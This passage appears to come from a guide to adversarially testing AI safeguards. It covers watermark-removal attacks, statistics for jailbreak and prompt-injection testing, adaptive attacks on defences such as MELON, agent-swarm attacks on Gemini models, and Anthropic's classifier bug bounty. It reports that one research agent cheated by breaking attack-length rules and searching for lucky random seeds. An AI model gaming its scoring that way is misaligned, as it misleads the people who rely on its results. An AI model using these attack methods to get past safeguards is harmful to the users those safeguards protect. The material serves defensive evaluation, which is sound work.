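These claims must hold "for every attack", so they are worst-case claims. An average-case test, which tries randomly chosen edits, can't check them, because an attacker will look for the edit that works.

An attacker may remove more marks by choosing a different edit for each image. Suppose one edit removes the mark from half the images, and a second edit removes it from the other half. Either edit alone leaves a detection rate of 50 per cent. But an attacker who can query the detector can remove every mark by trying one edit, checking whether it worked, and using the other if it didn't. A table with one row per edit won't show this, so testers should also count the images whose marks survived every edit they tried.

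Gowal and colleagues tested how the severity of edits affects watermark detection. When they combined edits at random strengths, the detector for VideoSeal-1.0, a watermark designed mainly for video, flagged about 85 per cent of marked images. With every edit at its most severe setting, it flagged 31 per cent. Detection of another watermark, SynthID-O, fell only from 99.96 to 98.06 per cent. An adaptive attacker might well get either detection rate lower, because the most severe settings are still a fixed list and aren't always the most damaging. Gowal and colleagues mention that a small rotation can fool neural networks more easily than a quarter turn.

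All these rates must be measured at one detection threshold. Suppose 99.9 per cent of unmarked images score below 0.5 if they are unedited and below 0.2 if they have been rotated, and most rotated marked images score about 0.3. A researcher who sets a separate threshold for each edit will use 0.2 for rotated images and catch most of the marked ones, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The deployed detector has no information about whether an image has been rotated, so it must use 0.5 for every image to protect ordinary photographs, and it misses nearly all the rotated marked images. Gowal and colleagues believe that earlier studies overlooked this and reported overly optimistic results.

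The company should fix the watermark detector's threshold before the attacks begin, because a higher threshold makes forgery harder but removal easier. If the removal and forgery tests each use the threshold that favours the defence, the company will report two good results that no single detector achieved.

### Why "cannot be removed" is the wrong claim

Even a carefully worded claim may be impossible for any watermark to meet. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality, and weak if it withstands only a specified set of changes. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the attacker has neither the key nor the detector and doesn't know which scheme the company uses.

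An attacker who wants to remove a watermark doesn't have to preserve the text. A student who wants to hand in a generated essay, for example, can use any unmarked essay that would get the same grade. Quality here means how well a response answers the prompt.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of a response. Zhang and colleagues call the judge a quality oracle, and it might be another language model asked to grade responses. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

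1. The attacker takes the marked response, makes a small random change, and checks the result. If the quality is at least as high as that of the original, she keeps the change. Otherwise she discards it and tries another.
2. By repeating this she wanders at random among the good responses. Mathematicians call such a process a random walk. If the walk can reach every good response and doesn't get caught in a regular cycle, then after enough steps its position depends hardly at all on where it started, much as a well-shuffled pack of cards shows nothing of its original order.
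3. Neither the random changes nor the quality check involves the watermark's secret key. So the response she ends up with has practically nothing to do with the key.
4. A detector with a false positive rate of $a$ flags a response unrelated to its key with probability at most $a$. It therefore misses the attacker's final response with probability of nearly $1-a$.

The company can't escape by making the detector more suspicious, because that raises $a$ for everyone else's writing too.

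The simpler form of the theorem guarantees half of this success rate, because it assumes only that the walk works from responses of at least median quality. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the guaranteed success rate is about 45 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version that guarantees nearly the full $1-a$, on the stronger assumption that the walk works from almost any starting quality.

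The proof also gives a cost. If the walk needs $T$ steps to forget its starting point, and each random change keeps the quality intact with probability $p$, the number of changes the attacker has to try grows in proportion to

$$\frac{T}{p}$$

With 200 steps and a one-in-two chance, that is about 400 tries.

To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks, including the red-and-green scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. They had Llama-2 7B, a small language model, continue news articles for about 200 tokens. A weaker model then rewrote one short stretch at a time, and a third model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, rejected changes that made the text worse. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations for the red-and-green scheme, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two.

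The result would be less interesting if the rewriting model could have written good articles by itself. To check this, the researchers had it write 40 articles without help, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked article every time. Checking quality at each step had let a weak model produce text that it couldn't have written on its own.

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to gain more than defenders as models improve, and they explain why with a thought experiment. A watermark requires the model to have several good responses to choose from. A user could ask for an essay that also satisfies an arbitrary mathematical condition, so strict that only one good essay meets it. A model that could comply would have only one response to give, so it couldn't embed a watermark. The models of 2023 couldn't meet such a condition, and the paper's actual attack doesn't depend on it.

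### Where the assumptions may fail

Some prompts, such as a set of equations with a prescribed solution format, have only one good answer. The random walk then has no other good answer to move to, but this doesn't help the defender, because such an answer can't carry a watermark.

The attacker may also be unable to get from one good response to another through small edits that each preserve quality. In a rhyming poem, changing the last word of a line usually spoils the rhyme, and the quality check rejects the result, so she has to change two lines at once. She can instead rewrite larger pieces, but a larger random change is less likely to leave the poem as good as before, so $p$ falls and she needs more attempts.

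The number of steps is a more serious uncertainty. The theorem gives the attacker's work in terms of $T$, but not how large $T$ is for real essays or images. If it were a billion, the watermark would be safe in practice even though it could be removed in theory. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which re-examines the assumptions, points out that the attacker also has trouble knowing when to stop, because she can't see the mark and, without a detector, can't tell whether 100 steps were enough. The size of each change also affects how quickly the result of the walk stops depending on its starting point.

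The proof also assumes a perfect judge of quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a response is easier than writing it, so a model good enough to write a response should be good enough to grade it, but they say they haven't proved this. *Sandcastles in the Storm* treats it as an open question whether the watermarked model can serve as the judge. A real judge will miss some faults, and these can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

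Finally, some attackers need more than an equally good response. Someone spreading a generated picture of a politician taking a bribe needs to keep both the politician and the bribe. This attacker has fewer acceptable images to move between, and the proof applies only if those images are still connected.

None of this justifies the claim that a watermark can't be removed. To support that claim, a company would have to show that one of the assumptions fails for its own watermark and content, however an attacker changes the content and judges its quality, and nobody has a method for showing that. A company can reasonably claim that removal requires a certain amount of resources. Zhang and colleagues admit that their attack isn't very efficient, because they designed it to work on any scheme. Testers should expect an attack tailored to a particular watermark to need fewer resources than the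 general one.

### How many tries are enough

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. The true success rate might still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

or 5 per cent. So the testers can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A handy approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tries. It takes 3,000 clean tries to get the limit down to 0.1 per cent, and 30,000 to reach 0.01 per cent.

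One per cent sounds low until someone tries repeatedly. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Even though the testers failed 300 times, an attacker who makes 100 attempts could still have a 63 per cent chance of getting through.

Supporting a strong claim can take far more tries than the attacker gets. If a company wants an attacker with 1,000 tries to have at most a 5 per cent chance of success, each try must have no more than about a 1 in 19,500 chance of succeeding. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 58,000 tries without a success, nearly 60 times as many as the attacker gets. They would have to automate the attacks, because people can't make that many tries by hand.

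Sample size also affects how precisely testers can estimate the false-positive rate. If a detector flags 10 of 10,000 unmarked images, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. Some researchers use fewer images by assuming that the detector's scores follow a particular mathematical distribution and calculating the rate from that. Gowal and colleagues found this misleading and relied on large sets of real images instead.

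All these figures assume independent tries, but an adaptive attacker learns from earlier ones. Someone trying the 300 keys on a ring one at a time may fail 299 times and is then certain to succeed, because each failure rules out a key. In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, only the attackers who could see their earlier attempts won any battles. The 1 per cent limit and the 63 per cent chance are therefore not guaranteed against an attacker who learns.

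Dependence between attempts can also mislead a tester. If she makes 300 attempts by rewording one idea, and the model happens to be trained against that idea, she learns about as much as she would from a few attempts. Her upper limit of 1 per cent applies only to rewordings of that idea.

It is better to count whole campaigns. The company hires, say, 30 testers, gives each the full budget, keeps them from sharing notes, and counts how many break the defence. The result then reflects whatever each tester learns during her campaign. If none of the 30 succeeds, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of such testers who would succeed is about 10 per cent. That limit is much higher than 1 per cent, but it is closer to what the company wants to know. It still applies only to attackers as skilled as the testers the company hired.

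### Cost-to-break curves

A success rate measured at one budget does little to predict the rate at another. A cost-to-break curve shows the share of campaigns that have succeeded by the time each has used a given budget of queries, money or hours of work.

Suppose 20 testers each get 1,000 queries. Two succeed within 10 queries, five within 100, and nine within 1,000, so the cumulative success rate rises from 10 per cent to 25 to 45. The calculation still includes the other eleven, as testers who would need more than 1,000 queries. If the company leaves them out and reports the average number of queries for the nine who succeeded, it will understate how many queries an attack takes.

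Curves can also cross. One filter might lose to 5 per cent of attackers at 10 queries and 90 per cent at 10,000, while another loses to 20 per cent at 10 queries and 25 per cent at 10,000. The first is better against casual attackers and the second against professionals. Testers who stopped at 10 queries would recommend the first filter even for use against professionals.

Zhang and colleagues plotted something close to such a curve. Averaged over 12 texts, the detection score of the red-and-green watermark fell steadily as the number of changes grew, while GPT-4's quality ratings stayed close to their starting level. Turning this into a cost-to-break curve requires a detection threshold. The researchers ran the attack until the average score fell below 1.645, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 5 per cent. A stricter rate of 0.1 per cent requires a threshold of about 3.1, so an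 attacker could remove the same watermark with fewer changes. The average score also doesn't show what share of texts escape detection. If the scores were spread evenly around 1.6, nearly half the texts would still be above 1.645.

A company should measure the cost of inventing an attack separately from the cost of repeating it. A specialist might spend three weeks and $20,000 finding a way to remove a watermark, after which each image costs a cent. The average cost is about $2,000 per image over the first ten images, but about 1.2 cents over ten million. Anyone else who obtains the specialist's program pays only the cent per image. For a watermark, the cost of repeating the attack probably matters more.

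The curve shows only the best attacks anyone has tried, so the true cost of breaking the defence is the same or lower. The curve also goes out of date as computing gets cheaper and the models attackers use get better, so a claim that removal costs at least $5 an image should include a date.

### Deciding what counts as a success

All of this depends on recognising when an attack has succeeded, which was easy when attackers were only trying to make a network mislabel a photograph. Rando and colleagues argue that this is much harder with language models, because whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Even people have trouble judging answers. For example, someone without training can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

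Since experts are expensive, testers usually have another language model judge the answers. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, so a successful attack is recorded as a failure. Finally, a defence may resemble its judge. In the extreme case, a company filters its model's answers with the same model that later grades them. Every answer that reaches the judge has already passed the same check, so the defence gets a perfect score even if it lets harmful answers through.

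Small judging errors matter most when real successes are rare. If the judge wrongly marks 2 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, 1,000 failed attacks will yield about 20 apparent successes. Subject experts can check those 20. They should also check a random sample of the apparent failures, in case the judge missed real successes. It helps to write the marking scheme in advance, listing the facts or steps an answer must contain to count as real help.

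Evaluators also need to decide what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user has gained nothing. Scoring attacks by what the user learned handles this case better than scoring them by the output text alone.

Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a target with a definite answer, such as a password the model must not reveal or an email it must not send. Prompt injection suits this approach because testers can check whether the assistant sent the email. Rando and colleagues recommend such well-defined problems for scientific work, but accept that vaguer demonstrations are worthwhile when the danger is clear and immediate. A company worried about weapons advice needs both kinds of test, because a model that guards a password well may still explain how to grow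 a pathogen.

Preserved quality is just as hard to measure. When Gowal and colleagues compared image watermarks, they collected 10,000 human ratings for each one and found that the standard automatic measures agreed poorly with those ratings. Two watermarks, VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q, scored well on the automatic measures but poorly with people, because the measures did not pick up small flaws that were obvious to viewers. A tester who relies on these measures could count an attack as a clean removal even though it visibly damaged the image.

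Human ratings of image quality also depend on what raters are shown. In Gowal and colleagues' study, staff compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, which makes small differences easy to spot. Outside raters saw only one version, as an ordinary viewer would, and looked for flaws. For a removal attack, showing a single image is usually the fairer test, because the attacker's audience never sees the original.

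The scoring in *Watermarks in the Sand* shows how the choice of scale can hide a loss of quality. In the main comparison, a text scored −1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred the original, +1 if it strongly preferred the attacked version, and 0 otherwise. A text that GPT-4 found slightly worse therefore scored the same as one it found equally good, so the average for the red-and-green scheme could be close to zero, at about −0.09, even if most of the texts had got a little worse. Zhang and colleagues also graded about 200 texts on a five-point scale and describe the loss as typically minor. After the attack, one of their sample essays refers to a "popularly believed scholarly statement" that "sparks a heated scholarly debate". A busy reader might accept that wording, but a teacher who has read the student's earlier essays might not, so the limit $e$ has to depend on whom the attacker needs to fool.

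## Building attacks that fit the defence

Once a company has stated its claim, a tester has to build the attack most likely to refute it. For each of the thirteen image defences they studied, Tramèr and colleagues learned how the defence worked, read its paper for reasons it might still fail, tested those hypotheses in small experiments, and only then built the final attack.

### From a design to an attack

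A defence usually rests on an assumption about what attackers will do, and the tester reads the design to find it. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, runs an assistant's task twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the material the assistant read in the first run. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to the material rather than to the user's request. This assumes that a planted instruction has the same effect whatever the user has asked for. A tester can therefore look for a planted instruction that works during the real task but does nothing during the summary.

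She then needs an objective, a number that rises as an attack gets closer to its goal. For MELON, it should reward the malicious action in the real run and penalise it in the summary run. Without the penalty, the search would drift towards injections that MELON catches. Nasr and colleagues built a similar two-part objective against Data Sentinel. An attack scored well if it redirected the main model while the checking model still output its secret word. An objective for removing a watermark also needs to reward both evading the detector and preserving the image, because a blank image would evade the detector.

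Most early attempts fail, and how they fail helps the tester decide what to change. If the assistant ignores the planted instruction, the wording may be unconvincing. If it obeys but a filter blocks the action, the tester has to find a way past the filter. If it attempts the action but gets one detail wrong, the attack has nearly worked. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) give partial credit for such near misses so that the attacker can build on them, but count only a practically exact match as a success.

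An attacking model can improve suddenly during training. Against Data Sentinel, the model began with simple attempts that all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into an attack that beat the defence. A tester who had stopped a little earlier would have reported that the defence was sound.

The tester also has to stay within the defence's threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack outside the stated limits doesn't refute the defence's claim, though it can be worth publishing because it may show that the defence has little practical use. They also ask inventors to try as hard as they can, once the defence is finished, to show that it doesn't work. That is hard for people who have just put great effort into making it work, which is one reason to bring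 in someone else.

### Four ways to run the search

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes the next batch.

Scoring matters because random guessing finds rare failures very slowly. In an example from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, a system fails on one input in a billion, so a million random tries have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. A score that records only "success" or "failure" is little better, so Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker in their search attack both a grade and the target's actual output.

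The loop takes four forms, which differ mainly in who or what makes the proposals:

| Form | Source of new proposals | Access needed | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | A calculation of which token changes should help | The model's parameters | Forcing a short, fixed output from a model the tester holds | Unstable on text |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model, retrained on its own results | Many queries | Learning the quirks of one mechanism | Settles on a few tricks, and exploits flaws in the score |
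| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier tries | Usually tens to hundreds of queries | A first serious test of almost any system | Results vary from run to run |
| People | Experience and imagination | An ordinary user's access | New designs and complicated systems | Slow, uneven and hard to repeat |

Reinforcement learning can work from the target's answers alone, but Nasr and colleagues also used the probabilities the target assigned to particular words, which many commercial services don't reveal. Their search attack keeps several separate pools of candidates so that one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas. They tried only two search algorithms, but they doubt that the exact choice matters much.

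Gradient attacks were the standard tool against image classifiers, but they have a poor record on text. One reason is that a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. The attack calculates a helpful direction as if words could vary smoothly, then has to pick a real token, which may not bring the predicted improvement. The process is also slow. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a string of 20 tokens.

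Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had further difficulties using GCG against assistants that operate tools. The tokens GCG chose could split differently when their text was tokenised again for the model. GCG also needs a fixed target output, and the exact command for a tool is long and easy to get wrong, so the researchers targeted a sentence agreeing to the task instead. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 24 per cent of runs and a search attack in 45 per cent. They attribute GCG's lower success rate to its instability when computing power is limited.

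The comparison doesn't fully isolate the difference between the two methods, because the search used GPT-5, a far stronger model than the target, to write its proposals. But a real tester can also use a strong model to attack a weak one. GCG's attacks on the small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5, so someone without access to a model's parameters can't easily make up for that by developing attacks on a smaller model.

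### Practising with a stand-in key

A watermark tester who follows Kerckhoffs's principle knows the design but lacks the secret key. She can still practise if she generates a key of her own. With this stand-in key she marks her own images, runs her own detector, and improves her attack as often as she likes without sending the company a single query. *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* expresses her goal as an objective. In simplified form, she looks for the attack $A$ that maximises

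$$\operatorname*{average}_{k}\Big[\,E_k\big(A(x_k)\big) + Q\big(A(x_k),\,x_k\big)\Big]$$

where $k$ is a key she might generate and $x_k$ is an image marked with it. $E_k$ measures how well the altered image escapes the detector for that key, and $Q$ measures how closely it resembles the marked original. She averages over keys because she doesn't know which one the company will use. In the study, practising on a single stand-in key was enough.

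Some watermark detectors include steps that have no gradient, so an attacker can't calculate how to change an image to lower the detector's score. She can instead mark many images with random messages under her own key and train a neural network to read the messages back. Because this network has a gradient, she can use it in place of the detector when practising the attack.

If the design is public, an attacker can do all this before the company releases anything, so the company should do it too. Its testers never need the real key, which removes one way for the key to leak. They can also practise on some keys and keep others for the final measurement.

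The keys that testers hold back help locate the weakness. If an attack works equally well on those keys, the fault is in the design, and replacing the company's key after release won't help. If it works only on the key used for practice, an outsider would first have to learn something about the real key. The company then depends on guarding that key and limiting queries to the detector, and a new key would at least protect new content.

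A stand-in for a text watermark with an ordinary key is easy to make, since the tester only has to pick another number. For a watermark like SynthID-Image, where the trained networks are the secret, the tester has to train a second encoder and detector. The company can do this more faithfully than an outsider because it has the training data and the recipe. Outsiders also have to practise on images from a public generator, which is usually weaker. Testers can run the attack once with the company's resources and once with only an outsider's, to see how much protection the company gets from keeping its recipe and generator private.

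Testing with stand-in keys doesn't show whether an attacker could extract the real one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say that a defence may keep a secret only if its owner can easily replace it and nobody can learn it through queries. A fixed random quantity added to every output is their example of a bad secret, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Testers need to try separately to extract the real key, using the same examples and queries that an outsider would have.

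### Was the attack strong enough?

A failed attack is evidence for the defence only if the attack could have succeeded. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote a checklist for assessing this. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which proposes a way to train image classifiers, goes through the checklist item by item in a later version. Testers of safeguards and watermarks can use similar checks.

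The simplest check is to run the attack with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, either it is broken or the task is impossible, and the tester has learned nothing about the defence. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues passed this check easily. The same baseline shows how much work the defence adds for the attacker. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, successful searches typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting. A watermark has no undefended version, but testers can try the attack on a deliberately weak one. They should also discard any watermarked image that the detector missed before the attack.

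Success should also rise as the attacker's budget grows. If it doesn't, the attack may not be using its feedback, or may be repeating one approach. Most of the searches in the twelve-defence study stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of their limit. A plateau can mean that the defence has held or that the search is stuck, and restarting the search from scratch helps to show which. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the final success rate is only a lower limit. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, on 13 per cent of tasks within 150 queries and on 34 per cent by the end of its budget of 320.

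An attacker who may distort the content without limit should almost always succeed. If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, swapping a marked image for an unrelated photograph should evade it 99.9 per cent of the time. If the swap succeeds less often, the false positive rate is wrong or the test has a bug, such as a program that keeps scoring the original image.

Text given to a safeguard has no comparable measure of distortion, but testers can instead check whether the assistant does the attacker's task when asked openly. AgentDojo lets them present the task as if it came from the user. If the assistant still doesn't do it, perhaps because it can't operate the tool, its failure to follow the same instruction when hidden isn't evidence that the defence works.

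Attackers with more knowledge should do at least as well as those with less, because they can always ignore what they know. Knowledge of MELON's design did raise the search's success rate. Kurakin and colleagues found the same when they let the attacker read the target's private reasoning, which raised successes against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 27 to 39 per cent of tasks. Hofer and colleagues' gradient attack fails this check, because it had full access to the small model's parameters and still did worse than a search that used only the model's answers. Its 24 per cent success rate is therefore due more to a weak attack than to a strong model, and a developer who had run only that attack would have been too optimistic about the model's safety.

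Finally, a person has to confirm that the successes are real. An automated attacker maximises whatever the tester measures, so it also exploits errors in the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their attacking model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it but showed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand for such errors, and in their public contest human judges ruled on appeals when the automatic scoring had gone wrong. If many successes fail this inspection, the tester has to fix the scoring and run the attack again, because the search used its attempts to beat the scorer.

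It also helps to guide an attack with one measure and count its successes with another. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to grade attempts during the search, but counted a success only when, according to AgentDojo, the assistant had actually sent the email or moved the money.

### People and machines

In the 2025 contest, people collectively did better than the automated search. The prizes, $500 for each of the 40 challenges, understate the cost of using human attackers, because most contestants won nothing and a company that paid hundreds of people by the hour would spend far more. Comparing the number of attempts is also unfair. A machine's attempt costs almost nothing, and the contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting trimmed versions.

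People are most useful where nobody yet knows what an attack would look like, because they can read an unfamiliar design, notice an odd assumption and try something that no program has in its repertoire. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system, which the contestants weren't told. Machines are better at large-scale testing because they can try thousands of tasks overnight and repeat the same campaign after each change to the defence. That work would be tedious for human experts and very expensive.

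Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks collected in a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then had sixteen AI agents work together in eight teams, each starting from a different strategy. The agents posted notes for one another and could look up the best attempts so far. In each of 100 invented tasks, they had to plant text that made an assistant take one harmless but unrelated action, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor.

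This table shows the share of tasks on which the agents succeeded within 150 queries, depending on which model played the attacker:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

A company that tested Argon only with the weaker attackers would have reported a perfect result. (In a second comparison in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 1 per cent against Argon.) The stronger attacker moved to promising ideas sooner and was better at making the unrelated action look necessary to the user's task.

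Even so, the study doesn't show that machines are now better attackers than people. The figure of under 1 per cent comes from replaying old attacks, which often fail against a new model. Skilled people attacking Argon directly might do much better. The agents also had an easier goal in one respect, since a model that has learned to avoid harm has less reason to refuse a harmless action. Kurakin and colleagues chose such actions to test whether a model obeys the wrong person, regardless of the harm. They also switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models.

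The agents became much stronger by sharing what they learned. Argon succeeded on 66 per cent of tasks when it attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed list of strategies, and on 95 per cent when it started with an empty list and added whatever had worked on earlier tasks. Testers who share notes will find more weaknesses, but keeping them apart gives a company a cleaner estimate of how many attackers would succeed. A company with enough money could run separate campaigns first and then let the testers pool their findings.

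Automated attackers also have gaps in their coverage. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing, and used to make GPT-5.6 more resistant. The attacker has had less practice with images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so human testers are especially valuable there. Once a company has trained a model to resist a particular attacker, a good result against that attacker is no longer strong evidence that the model is robust, so the final test needs an attacker that played no part in the training.

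### AI agents that write the attack

The attackers described so far mostly write inputs. Other researchers have asked whether an AI agent can do the earlier part of a tester's job, studying a published defence and writing a program that breaks it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 75 defences of image classifiers, 51 from researchers' own, often messy code and 24 from a self-study course that presents defences in tidy form. An agent succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

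The researchers split the job into the four steps a human would take: getting the defence running, making it possible to calculate a gradient through it, checking with a single small step that the gradient pointed in a useful direction, and building the full attack. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real code, completing these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively, a final success rate of about 21 per cent. On the course exercises, however, it broke 54 per cent, while an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent.

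Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. These failures don't show whether the defences are sound. Giving the agents the paper that described a defence didn't improve their results and sometimes made them worse. Carlini, Rando and colleagues add that human testers also tend to learn more from code than from papers.

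The model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At the higher price, even if only one try in five succeeded, breaking a defence would cost less than $20 in fees. That excludes the cost of the graphics card, the experts who built the agent and anyone who checks its work.

A year later, agents were improving the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents more than 30 published gradient attacks, their past results, and a program that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The agents proposed a method, coded it, read the score and tried again, up to about a hundred times. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open filter model from OpenAI, their best method succeeded on 80 per cent of 40 harmful requests kept back for the test. The best published method succeeded on 48 per cent.

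The agents also developed methods on three unrelated small models, where the task was to make the models output meaningless strings of tokens. The best of these methods, unchanged, made the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, print an attacker's chosen word in every test. The best earlier method, after careful tuning, succeeded in 82 per cent of tests. This suggests that the poor record of gradient attacks on text is partly due to poor algorithms. However, printing one word is much easier than making an assistant carry out a task, and these methods still need access to the model's parameters.

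Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. One agent ran out of honest improvements and began to cheat, using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. Its practice scores improved greatly, but its results on the held-out requests did not. Another cheated by finding a shortcut that suited the practice task, and the resulting method did worse than older ones against MetaSecAlign. A company that uses such agents therefore needs test material they have never seen.

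*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive this kind of automated search before anyone believes the claims made for it. That seems a reasonable minimum for a company testing its own model, since it already has the parameters and the agents can work overnight. A confirmed attack is useful however little it cost to find, but a failed search is much less useful because the agents may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, like those that couldn't run the old code. The company therefore still has to pay for checks on attack strength and for people who can study the failures.

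Not every company can test against an equally strong attacker. Kurakin and colleagues note that researchers rarely publish their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse. When they tried the one public attacker they could reproduce against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual protections on, it succeeded on 2 of 80 tasks, while a version of their own succeeded on 6 within 25 queries. Hofer and colleagues found that models with safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks. Google could use its newest model as the attacker, with the safety filters off. A small firm that rents a model from another company may have to use one that is weaker or refuses more often, and should name that model when it reports the result.

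## How developers test safeguards against misuse and prompt injection

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published long accounts of adaptive tests on their own safeguards. Anthropic wanted to stop users from getting help with weapons, while Google DeepMind wanted to stop planted instructions from making an assistant leak private data. Each developer changed its defence after attackers broke it, then ran new attacks on the revised version.

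### Anthropic's first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They chose this target because a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that gets only vague answers, and only to one question in ten, is of little use to that person.

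The defence has an input filter and an output filter, which the researchers call classifiers. To train them, the researchers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to allow (explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model without refusal training writes example questions and answers for each rule. Other programs translate, reword and disguise these examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and the researchers train the filters on the results. The output filter checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence.

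Anthropic tested a prototype defence through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described how the defence worked, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten.

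To grade the answers, Sharma and colleagues listed the key facts in an unguarded model's answers. They counted a jailbroken answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded one. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five answers, and the best participant reached six across all her submissions. Only four reports got past the defence on the hardest question and more than 30 did on the easiest, so a company could make the same filter look much better or worse by its choice of questions.

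The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and participants' reports of their hours, which may be too high. If people discover universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 4,720 hours is still compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours, using the rule of three (3 divided by the number of hours).

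Even that figure may overstate how well the filters work, because the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, which is reassuring, but the hours spent on beating the grader did little to test the filters. When the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16 per cent succeeded, probably because the prompts had drifted so far from the original questions.

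One report's apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a fault in the software around the output filter. The filter flagged the answer, but the system went on sending up to 128 tokens afterward. A real user would have benefited from that fault just as much, which is a good reason to attack the whole system as customers will use it.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for release. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller models as filters, many more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post on the same work, 86 per cent of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and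 the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. These results are far better than the prototype's, but they come from a fixed set of prompts. Some were designed to get around classifiers in general, but nobody had revised them after seeing how this version responded.

### A week in public

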